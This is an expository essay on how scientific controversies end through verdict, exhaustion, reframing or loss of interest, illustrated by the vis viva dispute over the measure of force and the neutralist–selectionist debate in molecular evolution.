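# Scientific disputes that ended by exhaustion, reframing or loss of interest

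## How a scientific dispute can end without a verdict

A scientific dispute is a sustained disagreement that members of a research community argue in public over years. Many disputes end roughly as a court case does: each side presents its evidence, the community weighs it, and one side turns out to have been right. Some long disputes ended without a verdict because the parties tired, their successors went to work on something else, or closer examination showed that the question was poorly posed.

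A dispute stops when people no longer argue about it. It has a verdict when the community accepts an answer to the original question on the basis of evidence or argument. Either can happen without the other. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, follows the quarrel over the safety of saccharin, a sweetener discovered in 1878. European governments that had banned it allowed it again during both world wars, when sugar ran short, and banned it in the years between. They did not make these changes because anyone had proved saccharin safe or harmful. In the United States, the toxicologist Harvey Wiley warned President Theodore Roosevelt against it in 1907. Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him every day, ended the conversation without settling the question: "Anybody who says saccharin is injurious to health is an idiot."

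### Three ways of sorting the endings

Scholars began to study endings systematically in the Hastings Project, an American research program that ran from 1978 to 1982. The resulting book, *Scientific controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, eds., 1987), contains two classifications that writers still use.

The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin proposed three types of ending. In Vallverdú's summary, "resolution" comes from evidence and reasoning, while "closure" comes from outside them, for instance from a new law or a court ruling. "Abandonment" means that everyone involved drops the matter, often because they have died, and the question stays unanswered. The argument between neutralists and selectionists over molecular evolution is a good modern example of abandonment. Vallverdú's own example is the argument between Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi over whether nerve cells are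 separate units or parts of a continuous network. It fits less well because, although both men died, neuroscientists did come to accept Cajal's view.

Tom Beauchamp, an ethicist, distinguishes five kinds of closure. In closure by sound argument, a correct argument settles the dispute. In closure by consensus, enough of those involved agree that the existing results are good enough, although no single argument was decisive. In procedural closure, the parties end the dispute by following a procedure set beforehand, whatever they privately think. In natural death, which McMullin calls abandonment, researchers move on to new problems and forget the old one. In negotiation, the parties agree on a deal acceptable to them. Negotiation seems an odd way to end a scientific dispute, but Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, was mainly asking whether ethical theory can settle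 moral controversies, where deals are fairly common. He also complained that the ordinary word "closure" blurs the difference between final resolution and an ending that falls short of it.

Vallverdú adds what he calls mimetic closure, a variant of closure by sound argument that is easy to mistake for it. For example, when the American Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, Swedish and Finnish authorities were preparing to follow within about three days, with no tests of their own.

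In *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal distinguishes discussions, disputes and controversies, which end in different ways. A discussion concerns a well-defined problem that the parties come to see is rooted in a mistake, and they can solve it by proof, calculation or a repeated experiment. A dispute, in his narrow sense, rests on differences of attitude or preference. The parties share no procedure for deciding it, so it can at most dissolve, and it tends to come back over some other topic. A controversy lies between the two. It begins with a specific problem and spreads to others, including which methods are sound, while each side accumulates arguments to tilt what he calls the "balance of reason". Dascal says that controversies are resolved, which he distinguishes from being solved or dissolved.

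Dascal himself did most of the work of matching his scheme to the other two:

| How it ends | McMullin | Beauchamp | Dascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and accepted methods decide | Resolution | Sound argument | Solution of a discussion |
| An authority or a set procedure ends it | Closure | Procedure | Dissolution of a dispute |
| The parties come to terms | No separate type | Consensus, negotiation | Resolution of a controversy |
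| The parties still disagree but understand the problem better | No separate type | No separate type | Resolution of a controversy |
| Everyone leaves | Abandonment | Natural death | Set aside |

The word "resolution" is a trap here. For McMullin it always means a verdict. For Dascal it may mean that the community has found one side's arguments weightier, or that the parties have arrived at modified positions they can all accept, or merely that they now see what divides them. Only some of these are verdicts. Vallverdú dismisses the contrast between solving and resolving as a somewhat childish play on words, which is harsh, though for anyone who wants to know whether a question got an answer McMullin's scheme is the better tool. (Vallverdú finds that one too simple as well, except as an introduction.)

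Dascal improves on the others in what he notices about disputes that end without agreement. The economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, for example, began one round of their long correspondence with the corn laws, which restricted grain imports into England, but were soon arguing about profits, wages, the demand for luxuries, and whether a theory should fit the facts closely or follow from general principles. A controversy like this can end with the parties no closer to agreement. Dascal holds that they and later analysts still regard it as productive, because it has clarified the problem, exposed a disagreement about concepts or methods, or sent research in a new direction. The next advance is often a position that neither side held.

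People who have spent twenty years on an argument may call it productive whatever came of it. Billon and Vellozzo (2022) respond to the pessimistic view that the best explanation for a dispute's persistence is that the dispute is pointless. They argue that the parties to a well-known controversy in mathematics disagreed about something real, the best way to understand the topic, and that such a disagreement can in principle be settled and lead to a theoretical breakthrough. This one case is enough to refute the claim that persistent disputes are always pointless, but it does not show how many of them are pointless.

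### An answer without a winner

A dispute in which neither side wins may still end in a verdict, and the Devonian controversy in geology is a clear example. It began in the 1830s, when the English geologist Henry De la Beche reported fossils typical of the Coal formation in strata that geologists considered far older. His report cast doubt on the principle geologists used to identify formations, that the same fossils mark the same formation everywhere. Coal was also the fuel of the Industrial Revolution, so a mistake about where to look for it could be expensive. Other leading geologists, including Charles Lyell and Roderick Murchison, immediately questioned whether De la Beche had his facts right.

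About a dozen geologists then argued, at times bitterly, for some eight years. In *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, Rudwick (2016) describes reconstructing the argument from letters, field notebooks and reports of meetings, which were complete enough for him to follow changes of mind month by month and sometimes day by day. At the start, most of the group kept the rocks among the ancient strata, while a minority assigned the fossil-bearing ones to the Coal. Each camp made concessions under pressure from the other, and after a confused middle period an interpretation emerged that neither had foreseen. The rocks with the coal plants were of Coal age, but those beneath them belonged to a previously unrecognized period, now called the Devonian. Nearly everyone accepted this quickly, except for two holdouts who also disagreed with each other.

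Rudwick rejects the idea that one side won, but he also thinks the outcome was more than a compromise, because geologists now knew something that none of them had known before. They had established how old the rocks were, and geologists still accept that answer, so the dispute ended in what McMullin calls a resolution.

The dispute over continental drift produced a winner, but the verdict was on a different question from the original one. Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined, and he gave great weight to the similar life forms on continents that now lie far apart. Geologists adopted a much modified form of drift some sixty years later, but the decisive evidence came from paleomagnetism, the study of the magnetism preserved in ancient rocks. According to Dascal, the original problem about plants and animals remains unsolved. That is probably too strong, because a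 shared continent partly explains shared fossils. Still, historians who ask whether a dispute was settled first have to specify which question they mean.

### Exhaustion, reframing and loss of interest

Researchers can abandon a dispute without a verdict because it is exhausted or because they lose interest. A dispute is exhausted when neither side has new evidence or arguments that move the other, although both may keep repeating themselves for a long time. Loss of interest means that researchers turn to other work, which they may do while there is still plenty to find out.

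In reframing, researchers replace the disputed question with another, so the old positions no longer compete in the same way. McMullin and Beauchamp don't treat this as a separate category, but the sociologist of technology Wiebe Bijker does. In Vallverdú's account, Bijker holds that a controversy can close when people conclude that they posed the problem badly and redefine it. Vallverdú thinks this idea is useful only for limited and very specialized controversies. But the case of the luminiferous ether, the medium physicists once thought light needed to travel through, suggests that reframing can also end larger disputes, since relativity let physicists drop one of the main questions of their field.

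For telling exhaustion, loss of interest and reframing apart, the content of the papers is more useful to a historian than their number alone, which also falls after a verdict. In an exhausted dispute, the same authors go on publishing with the same data, and nobody changes sides. When interest is lost, they publish on other subjects and no students take their places. After a reframing, the number of papers may rise, but the wording of the question has changed and former opponents are working on the new version together.

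Later textbooks are the best check on how a dispute ended. If there was a verdict, textbook writers state the answer and may well not mention the dispute. Rudwick remarks that modern geologists have almost completely forgotten the Devonian controversy, although they use its result all the time. If the dispute was abandoned, textbook writers either drop the question or list both views without choosing between them. If the question was reframed, those who still mention the old version are likely to explain why nobody should put it that way any more.

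Real cases mix these signs. Since the mid-twentieth century, evolutionary biologists have argued over whether new species almost always form after geography has separated two populations, or fairly often form without such a barrier. *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge* (Kovaka and Novick 2024) traces how the dispute changed. In 1963 Ernst Mayr wrote that biologists generally accepted geographic separation as almost the only route in animals. Theoretical models made speciation without a barrier look possible in the 1960s and less rare in the 1980s. Biologists then argued about how often it happens. More recently, some have questioned the distinction itself, which is a step toward reframing. Others have urged colleagues to stop classifying particular cases and move on to other work, which looks like loss of interest. Nobody has established the frequency.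 Kovaka and Novick consider this typical of disputes over how often each of several known causes operates.

Observers with different theories of science can also disagree about whether a dispute ended in a verdict. Martin and Richards (1995), in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, illustrate this with vitamin C. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more a day could control or ease cancer. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran two randomized trials, in 1979 and 1985, and both were negative. Martin and Richards tell the story as different schools would. A positivist, who starts from current scientific opinion, would say that the trials refuted Pauling. A constructivist, who looks for social causes behind accepted and rejected beliefs alike, would say that the researchers designed the trials around their own idea of how a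 cancer drug should work, and that the profession then denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials. In McMullin's terms, the first account describes a resolution and the second a closure. Two negative randomized trials are evidence by any ordinary standard, so "verdict" seems the fairer word, even if the profession also treated Pauling as the second account describes.

### When the evidence cannot decide

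Sometimes a dispute is exhausted because the evidence supports both sides equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* has an everyday example. You spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If *a* is the number of apples and *r* the number of oranges, then

*a* + 2*r* = 10.

This rules out six oranges. Assuming that you bought some of each, it leaves one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three and four, or four and two. Two people arguing from the price alone can't narrow it down further. Counting the fruit in the bag would settle the question, because the four possibilities give totals of nine, eight, seven and six. Underdetermination of this kind, which Kovaka and Novick call "transient", lasts until new evidence breaks the tie. A dispute abandoned in this state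 can return when somebody finds a way to get that evidence.

A dispute is even harder to settle when the two theories are empirically equivalent, meaning that they predict the same result for every possible observation. The University of Pittsburgh handout *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020) repeats the traditional definition, which is that such theories have the same class of empirical consequences. Suppose one person holds that everything in the world halves in size each night, and another holds that nothing does. The first adds that rulers, beds and eyes all shrink in proportion and that the forces between things adjust to match. In the morning the bed measures exactly what it did before, and no instrument could settle the dispute because it would have shrunk too.

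Some philosophers go much further and claim that every successful theory has rivals of this sort, so that no possible evidence could single out one theory. If they were right, no dispute would end on the evidence alone, and something else, perhaps social pressure, would have to explain why scientists agree as often as they do. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the thesis "little more than speculation based on an impoverished account of induction". The Devonian case is at least awkward for it, because a dozen stubborn people with rival interpretations, several of whom examined the rocks themselves, nearly all came round to the same view. It seems more sensible to require that underdetermination be shown for each dispute separately.

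Two theories proved to be empirically equivalent may still be different accounts of the world, one of them true, in which case no observation will ever reveal which. Or they may be a single theory in two notations. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* record that philosophers have worked a good deal on how to tell these cases apart. The answer matters for how a dispute should end, because if there was only ever one theory, the parties had nothing to reach a verdict about.

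## Separating two meanings of one word: the dispute over the force of a moving body

From 1686 until well into the eighteenth century, European natural philosophers argued about how to measure the "force" of a moving body. Followers of René Descartes measured it by mass times speed, *mv*. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and his followers measured it by mass times speed squared, *mv*², which Leibniz came to call *vis viva*, Latin for "living force". This notation is modern; the first disputants wrote of the "size" or "bulk" of bodies and reasoned in proportions. Physicists now call neither quantity force. The first is close to momentum, and the second is twice the kinetic energy. The dispute is the simplest case of reframing, because physicists replaced one question with two, and each side's quantity answers one of them.

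### Leibniz's falling weights

Descartes held that God, being unchanging, keeps the total quantity of motion in the world the same. He calculated this quantity by multiplying each body's size by its speed and adding the results, ignoring direction. Two equal bodies approaching each other at the same speed therefore had twice the motion of one of them, whereas their momenta in the modern sense add up to zero.

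Leibniz attacked this principle in a short paper of 1686. His argument, as Shimony explains in *Leibniz and the vis viva controversy*, starts from two assumptions that Leibniz thought any Cartesian would grant. The first is that a falling body acquires exactly the force needed to raise it back to the height it fell from. The second is that raising 1 pound by 4 ells (an ell is an old unit of length) takes the same force as raising 4 pounds by 1 ell. So a 1-pound body that falls 4 ells lands with the same force as a 4-pound body that falls 1 ell.

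Galileo had already shown that the square of a falling body's speed is proportional to the height of the fall. The light body falls four times as far, so it lands twice as fast. If the heavy body's speed is 1, the Cartesian measure gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the light body and 4 × 1 = 4 for the heavy one, although their forces should be equal. Squaring the speed makes the two values equal, since 1 × 2² = 4 and 4 × 1² = 4.

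In 1686 Leibniz said only that one should estimate force from the effect it can produce, such as the height to which it can lift a weight. He stated the rule explicitly nine years later in *Essay in Dynamics* (1695), where he distinguished living force, which belongs to bodies in motion, from "dead" force, such as the push of a weight that has not begun to move.

A Cartesian, the abbé Catelan, replied within months. According to Le Ru (2021), in *Les forces vives de la formation de l'esprit scientifique*, he objected that a force needs double the time to act in proportion to the square of the speed, and that in a single unit of time it acts in proportion to the speed alone. The light body does fall for twice as long as the heavy one, and Leibniz had left time out of the comparison. Catelan thought this made it pointless to distinguish force from motion, which doesn't follow, but he had found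 half of the eventual solution.

### Balls dropped into clay

The Dutch natural philosopher Willem 's Gravesande brought experiments into the dispute in the early 1720s. *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (2013) describes a strange consequence of the Cartesian measure that he had worked out first. If force is proportional to speed, a body needs only twice as much force to climb 4 feet as it gains by falling 1 foot. If it descends 4 feet in four separate 1-foot drops, giving up all its force to a solid step each time, it delivers four units of force but needs only two to return to the top. A machine could run forever on the difference. 's Gravesande could not simply dismiss this as absurd, because he was also involved in a public argument about whether an inventor calling himself Orffyreus had discovered perpetual motion.

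He then dropped weights onto beds of wax or soft clay and measured the depth of each dent. The results convinced him that the force of a falling body is proportional to the height of its fall, and so to the square of its speed. Giovanni Poleni had published similar observations in 1718. In a 1740 textbook, the French physicist Émilie du Châtelet combined Leibniz's idea with 's Gravesande's observations, as *The Marquise du Chatelet* (2014) recounts.

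These experiments did not end the argument. An opponent could accept every measurement and still give Catelan's answer, that the faster ball makes a deeper dent because it pushes for longer. In 1728 Samuel Clarke, an English ally of Newton, attacked 's Gravesande's conclusions, and Jean-Jacques Dortous de Mairan, later the permanent secretary of the Paris Academy of Sciences, wrote a memoir against living forces. Du Châtelet remarked in her textbook that Mairan had said everything that could be said for a bad cause. Stung, he published a condescending open letter in 1741 accusing her of misreading him and of plagiarism, and she answered it with some irony. Le Ru thinks the exchange did much for her scientific reputation, though it did not change how either side interpreted the clay experiments.

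### Force over time and force over distance

Suppose that a constant force *F* brakes a body of mass *m* moving at speed *v*. The body loses speed at the rate *F*/*m*, so the time it takes to stop is *t* = *mv*/*F*. Its average speed while stopping is *v*/2, so the distance it covers is *d* = (*v*/2) × *t* = *mv*²/2*F*. Rearranged, these are

*F* × *t* = *mv*  and  *F* × *d* = ½*mv*².

Doubling the speed therefore doubles the stopping time and quadruples the stopping distance. Force added up over time gives momentum, and force added up over distance gives kinetic energy. Because 's Gravesande measured a distance, the depth of dents in clay, his results were bound to support Leibniz, whereas measuring the stopping time would have supported the Cartesians.

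Leibniz's own two bodies show the same thing if one unit of braking force acts on each of them after its fall:

| | 1 pound, fallen 4 ells | 4 pounds, fallen 1 ell |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 1 |
| Mass × speed | 2 | 4 |
| Time to stop | 2 | 4 |
| Mass × speed squared | 4 | 4 |
| Distance to stop | 2 | 2 |

The two bodies travel the same distance before stopping, but the heavy one takes twice as long. They therefore have "equal force" if force is measured by stopping distance, but not if it is measured by stopping time. A table listing both measures removes the need to choose between them.

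### Whether d'Alembert ended the dispute

The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert usually gets the credit. In the preface to his *Treatise on Dynamics* (1743), he argued that people have no clear idea of the force of a moving body beyond its ability to overcome or resist obstacles. He saw no harm in using one measure when an obstacle balances a body and another when it gradually slows the body down. He wrote that the question was perfectly useless to mechanics. In the second edition (1758), which Le Ru also quotes, he added that two mathematicians who disagree about living forces will always reach the same solution to a problem in mechanics if both solve it correctly. He left everyone free to decide the question as they liked, since all that remained was a futile metaphysical discussion or "une dispute de mots", a dispute about words, which was even less worthy of philosophers.

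Ernst Mach, the physicist and historian of mechanics, accordingly dated the dispute from 1686 to 1743. Shimony names Thomas Hankins, Larry Laudan and Carolyn Iltis among the historians who have challenged this view, and later writings support them. According to *Spreading scientific philosophies with instruments* (2012), the English physicist George Atwood discussed the rival claims of *mv* and *mv*² at length in his 1784 treatise on motion. Joseph-Louis Lagrange raised the question of living forces again in 1788. A century later Engels, in *Dialectics of Nature*, was still disputing d'Alembert's "final verdict". He agreed that purely mathematical mechanics could do without the question, but complained that this left the physical significance of *mv*² unexplained.

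D'Alembert stated the solution, the contrast between force acting over a time and force acting over a distance, only in 1758, and Roger Boscovich had anticipated him. Shimony adds, following Hankins, that Leibniz and some of his contemporaries already knew the correct mathematical relations.

D'Alembert was not neutral, and it suited him to rule that the question had no content. Le Ru argues that the dispute was largely about which principles of mechanics are basic and which are derived. D'Alembert had his own principle, which reduces problems of motion to problems of equilibrium, and he wanted to derive the conservation of living force from it as a theorem.

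D'Alembert's claim about the two mathematicians is also weaker than it looks. *The wedge and the vis viva controversy* compares the two camps' attempts to calculate the mechanical advantage of a wedge, a standard problem of the time. The method based on velocities and the method based on displacements were "not at all on par" in their ability to solve it. This doesn't contradict d'Alembert, who wrote only about correct solutions, but how easily people can reach the correct solution also matters to mechanics.

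The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell agreed with d'Alembert that the dispute was about words. He also wrote that it lost all interest and importance for mathematicians because of the turn dynamics then took. This is probably closer to what happened than the story that d'Alembert's preface ended the dispute by itself. D'Alembert explained well why mathematicians could stop arguing, but they stopped at different times, several of them long after he had told them to.

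### What nature conserves

The parties also disagreed about which quantity stays the same when bodies collide, and here the Cartesians were wrong. In 1668 and 1669 John Wallis, Christopher Wren and Christiaan Huygens sent papers on collisions to the Royal Society in London. Their results implied that Descartes's total of *mv*, which ignores direction, can change. The total stays the same if motion in one direction counts as positive and motion in the opposite direction as negative. The total of *mv*² also stays the same if the bodies are perfectly elastic.

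An example that Leibniz used shows how the three totals differ. Body A has mass 3 and speed 2, and body B has mass 2 and speed 3. They collide head-on and stop. Descartes's total falls from 6 + 6 = 12 to 0. The directed total is 6 − 6 = 0 before the collision and 0 after it. The living force falls from 12 + 18 = 30 to 0, which seems to contradict Leibniz's view that it is conserved. He answered that the small parts of the bodies had absorbed it, so the world had lost none. He could not show this, and he did not connect the missing living force with heat, as physicists later did, but he was making a claim about the world, and it was largely correct.

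The dispute did settle whether the principle behind Descartes's rules of collision was correct, and the evidence persuaded at least one leading French Cartesian, Nicolas Malebranche. In 1692, under pressure from Leibniz, he gave up some of the rules but kept the principle. In 1698 he wrote to Leibniz that he could not make experience fit the principle, and that only motion in a given direction stays the same.

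Shimony shows that Leibniz himself accepted both conservation laws, of directed *mv* and of *mv*², half a century before d'Alembert. He preferred the second on metaphysical grounds. Directed motions can cancel, so a world that conserved only their total could run down until God had to start it again, and Leibniz thought such a world unworthy of its maker. Living force, *mv*², is never negative, so it cannot cancel. But his clearest statement of this view was in essays that nobody published until the nineteenth century, and Immanuel Kant still claimed in his first book that Leibniz had rejected Descartes's law without reservation. Shimony blames Leibniz for this, which seems right. Since Leibniz accepted both laws, his actual question was which is more fundamental, and d'Alembert's ruling did not answer it.

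### Chalmers's test

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to check whether a dispute is verbal. By his definition, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about what a term in it means, and the whole dispute arises from that disagreement. His standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree on how the man and the squirrel moved, and disagree only about what "goes round" means.

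The test is to bar the contested term and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, not just verbally, and whose settlement would help settle the original dispute. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. Otherwise, with one kind of exception, it was wholly verbal.

Without the words "force" and "living force", Leibniz and Catelan can agree that a body at double speed rises four times as high and takes twice as long to do it, and they have nothing left to dispute about the measure of force. They still disagree about whether the total of mass times speed, ignoring direction, is the same after every collision as before. People could also dispute, without using the word "force", whether the small parts of soft bodies take up the lost *mv*² when the bodies stop each other.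 D'Alembert was therefore right to call the dispute verbal only as far as it concerned the measure of force.

Chalmers also insists that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another. This helps to explain why d'Alembert and his critics can both sound convincing. In 1686 some defenders of *mv* believed Descartes's false conservation law. By the 1740s a defender could well hold the correct version, which takes direction into account, and that person's argument with a Leibnizian about the true measure of force was much closer to a verbal dispute like the one over James's squirrel.

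Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that if a philosophical dispute really is merely verbal, it should be declared over. Some biologists say the same of the dispute between kin selection and group selection, which they claim differ only in wording. This advice is risky when a dispute is only partly verbal, because people who follow it may abandon a good question, such as what happens to *mv*² in soft collisions, along with the bad one.

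Chalmers acknowledges that anyone using his test must already be able to recognize clear cases of verbal and substantive disagreement, so it can't be applied mechanically. Some verbal disputes matter a great deal, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder. The third step has an exception, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", barring it might leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He thinks this happens in English only with very basic concepts. Leibniz and Catelan had no word for energy, but they could state their disagreement in terms of heights, times and speeds, except perhaps for the question of what it means for one law of nature to be more fundamental than another.

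## Losing interest: how much of molecular evolution is due to selection

In the dispute over living force, each side was measuring something different. In a relative frequency dispute, both sides agree that a theory explains some cases but not all, and they argue over the proportion. This definition comes from Kovaka and Novick, who follow the philosopher John Beatty. Evolutionary biologists have had many such disputes. In many species, for example, males have evolved extravagant displays that attract mates. The displays may advertise good genes, or females may simply happen to prefer them. Biologists accept that both mechanisms can work, and they have argued for decades about which is more common.

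Such disputes are seldom settled. Researchers typically argue hard for decades and then lose interest, a pattern the historian Michael Dietrich calls depolarization. One of his cases is the neutralist–selectionist dispute over whether most changes in proteins and genes spread through a species by chance or because they are useful. It faded in the 1980s, just as the evidence researchers had been waiting for began to arrive.

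### From whether to how often

Disputes about relative frequency tend to begin with a theory that seems to explain every case. Somebody proposes a second cause, and defenders of the original theory reply that this cause could not work. Once theorists show that it could, the two sides argue about whether it ever operates in nature, and then about how often.

The dispute over whether new species can form without a geographic barrier followed this course. This process, called sympatric speciation, at first looked nearly impossible because interbreeding keeps mixing the two groups' genes. Suppose some insects of one species do best on apples and others on hawthorn berries. Selection can favor both types over anything in between, but they will become separate species only if apple insects also mate mostly with each other. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in each generation, tends to separate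 the genes for thriving on apples from the genes for choosing apple mates. Theorists later found ways around this problem. For instance, recombination seldom separates the two sets of genes if they lie close together on a chromosome. Family trees built from molecular data then helped biologists identify actual cases, and the main question became how often sympatric speciation happens.

To learn how often species arise in sympatry rather than through geographic separation, biologists would have to work out how each species in a fair sample arose. This is difficult because both processes can produce two related species living side by side. Populations that geography once separated may have met again. A precise answer might also disappoint, because if somebody proved that 8 percent of animal species arose in sympatry, biologists still wouldn't know which ones, or why. Kovaka and Novick find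 this worry in Beatty's earlier work, and it may explain why researchers leave such questions without much regret.

### Kimura's calculation

Until the late 1960s, most biologists assumed that genes, like bodies, evolve mainly by natural selection. In 1968 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most molecular changes that spread through a species are neutral, meaning they do not affect survival or reproduction. He argued that they spread by genetic drift, the random variation in how many copies of each gene one generation passes to the next.

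His central result takes only a few lines. In a population of *N* individuals that each carry two copies of a gene, there are 2*N* copies. Let μ be the chance that a copy acquires a new neutral mutation in one generation. The population then gains 2*N*μ new neutral mutations per generation on average. Most of them soon disappear by chance. But given enough time, every copy in the population will descend from just one of the 2*N* copies that exist today, and since drift favors none of them, each has a chance of 1/(2*N*) of being that one. This is also the chance that a new neutral mutation spreads to the whole population, or reaches "fixation". Neutral mutations therefore reach fixation at the rate

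2*N*μ × 1/(2*N*) = μ.

Population size cancels out. Suppose μ is one in a million. A population of 1,000 gains a neutral mutation every 500 generations, and one in 2,000 of these reaches fixation, so one is fixed every million generations. A population of a million gains two neutral mutations every generation, but each has one chance in two million of reaching fixation, so the rate is the same.

If the mutation rate is steady, neutral changes should accumulate steadily. Comparisons of the same protein in different species had shown roughly this pattern, which was hard to explain if adaptation drove the changes, because bodies do not evolve at a constant rate. Kimura's theory also predicted how much variation a species should contain at any one time. The amount depends on the mutation rate multiplied by the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would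 drift as much as the real one.

In the formula, μ is the rate of neutral mutations only. If nine out of ten changes to a protein damage it and the tenth is neutral, the protein evolves at a tenth of the total mutation rate. Jack King and Thomas Jukes suggested this refinement in 1969, and Kimura soon adopted it. From then on, neutralists and selectionists agreed that harmful mutations are numerous and that selection removes them, but disagreed about the mutations that remain.

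### What the selectionists held

The selectionists disagreed with Kimura about two things. The first was why proteins differ between species. They held that most of the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that differ between, say, a human protein and its mouse counterpart had spread because they were useful.

Selectionists and neutralists also disagreed about variation within a species. In the 1960s geneticists began to separate variants of the same enzyme by drawing them through a gel with an electric current, and they found several variants of many enzymes in many species. Selectionists thought that balancing selection kept these variants in the population, as happens when individuals with two different versions of a gene do better than individuals with two identical ones. Neutralists thought that the variation was temporary and that the variants were slowly drifting toward fixation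 or loss.

Selectionism was harder to test than neutralism because selection takes many forms, and testing a model of one reveals little about the others. Neutralists could calculate what to expect, but their predictions did not settle the dispute. John Gillespie, a leading selectionist, argued that proteins evolve too irregularly for the simple neutral model, and that several models of selection would produce a molecular clock about as regular as the one observed. Species with huge populations also had far less genetic variation than the neutral formula predicts, a puzzle called Lewontin's paradox after the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Neutralists could reply that even a huge population may have gone through recent crashes, which remove variation, while selectionists could point out that a useful mutation carries neighboring DNA with it as it spreads, which also removes variation there.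 By the end of the 1970s each side could explain most of the other's findings.

### DNA sequences and the end of the argument

In the early 1980s, many geneticists expected DNA sequences to settle the dispute. Instead, the argument faded in the mid to late 1980s. In *Half a Century of Controversy*, Galtier (2024) counts a 1989 article by Gillespie among the last to directly address the original case for the neutral theory.

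One reason was that most of the new data had little to do with proteins. Much DNA does not code for protein, and many mutations in the DNA that does are synonymous, meaning they leave the amino acid unchanged. In 1983 Martin Kreitman published the sequences of 11 copies of a fruit-fly gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. He found more than forty variable sites, but only one changed an amino acid, which was the kind of change the dispute was about.

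The sequences also showed that DNA with no apparent function evolves fastest and varies most, as the neutral theory predicts, and in the mid-1980s neutralists wrote books that more or less declared victory. But the selectionists didn't care about this result, because their claims were about working proteins. They could concede that mutations in useless DNA are neutral without giving up any of those claims.

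Geneticists also lacked adequate theory for interpreting the new data. They had developed their mathematics for enzyme variants that they could treat one at a time. A DNA sequence shows dozens of variable sites side by side, and neighboring sites tend to be inherited together, so selection at one affects the others. Four years passed before Kreitman and two colleagues published a statistical test that gave convincing evidence that selection had maintained the one amino-acid variant in the gene he had studied.

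This dispute ended through loss of interest rather than exhaustion, because geneticists had more new evidence than ever and turned to studying how they could use it. According to a 1991 textbook, any adequate theory of evolution must be consistent with both drift and selection, a point neither side had denied.

### The neutral model as a null hypothesis

Kimura's model remained in use after the dispute as a null hypothesis, the default assumption that a statistical test is designed to reject. To detect selection, a geneticist has to know what the data would look like without it, and the neutral model predicts this in detail. Almost every statistical test for selection on DNA has used the model.

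The test that John McDonald and Kreitman published in 1991 is a good example. It compares variation within a species with the differences between that species and a relative, and uses synonymous changes as a yardstick. Suppose that a geneticist counts these sites in a set of genes:

| | Variable within the species | Different between the species |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an amino acid | 20 | 60 |
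| Synonymous | 100 | 100 |

If all these changes were neutral, the ratio of amino-acid changes to synonymous ones would be the same within the species as between the two species. Within the species it is 20 to 100, so the 100 synonymous differences between the species should be accompanied by about 20 amino-acid differences, but there are 60. A useful mutation spreads quickly, so it spends little time as a variant within the species but leaves a lasting difference between species. The 40 extra differences are therefore evidence of selection, and they suggest that two thirds of the 60 were adaptive.

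One assumption behind the estimate is that selection against harmful changes has been equally strict throughout, but surveys of primates, birds, fruit flies and the plant *Arabidopsis* suggest that its strictness seldom stays constant for long.

During the 1990s, geneticists using tests like these found a good deal of selection in fruit flies. Regions of the genome with little recombination had unusually little variation, which suggests that selection at some sites removes variation at neighboring sites. Geneticists also found evidence of selection on some synonymous mutations, which many of them had regarded as neutral. The neutral theory was becoming less convincing as a description of fruit flies, but geneticists relied on it more than ever as a baseline.

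### The return of the dispute

In 2018 Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued that genome data contradict the neutral theory, and a year later Jeffrey Jensen and six colleagues published a defense of it. De Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2024), in *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate*, write that the debate "continues unabated". Galtier calls it intense at the end of the twentieth century and still palpable since. The argument that ended quietly in the 1980s was over enzyme variants and protein clocks, while the newer one extends to genome size, the control of genes and much else. Galtier adds that people studying variation within species now try to measure how much neutral and selective processes each contribute, and no longer ask whether the neutral theory is right.

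Estimates of the share of amino-acid substitutions (changes that reached fixation) that were adaptive still range from nearly zero in some studies to roughly 90 percent in others. Galtier attributes part of this range to differences in the genes chosen and the methods used. Still, in many groups of organisms the ratio of amino-acid changes to synonymous ones is higher between species than within them, as in the invented table above. He concludes that a substantial fraction of amino-acid substitutions are not neutral, which contradicts the founders of the neutral theory. Some of these substitutions may have helped by repairing proteins that earlier mutations had damaged, without adapting the species to anything new.

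Evidence also supports a role for drift. In 1973 Tomoko Ohta, Kimura's colleague, extended the neutral theory to very slightly harmful mutations. Selection removes these from a large population, but in a small one drift can carry some to fixation. Species with small populations should therefore accumulate more amino-acid changes relative to synonymous ones, and extensive data from plants and animals show this pattern.

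Part of the trouble is that "the neutral theory" can refer to several claims. De Jong and colleagues distinguish Kimura's original hypothesis, the version that allows for many harmful mutations, and Ohta's version. Many tests examine predictions of strict neutrality, in which selection plays no part, but none of the three versions makes that claim. Neutrality is generally accepted for DNA as a whole in many species, so the remaining dispute is about proteins. De Jong and colleagues also list arguments they consider invalid, five against the neutral hypothesis and four against the selectionist one. These include the arguments that the molecular clock's irregularity refutes the neutral hypothesis and that its rough constancy refutes the selectionist one. They think that once the invalid arguments are dropped, the two camps agree on a great deal, but not on how often positive selection occurs.

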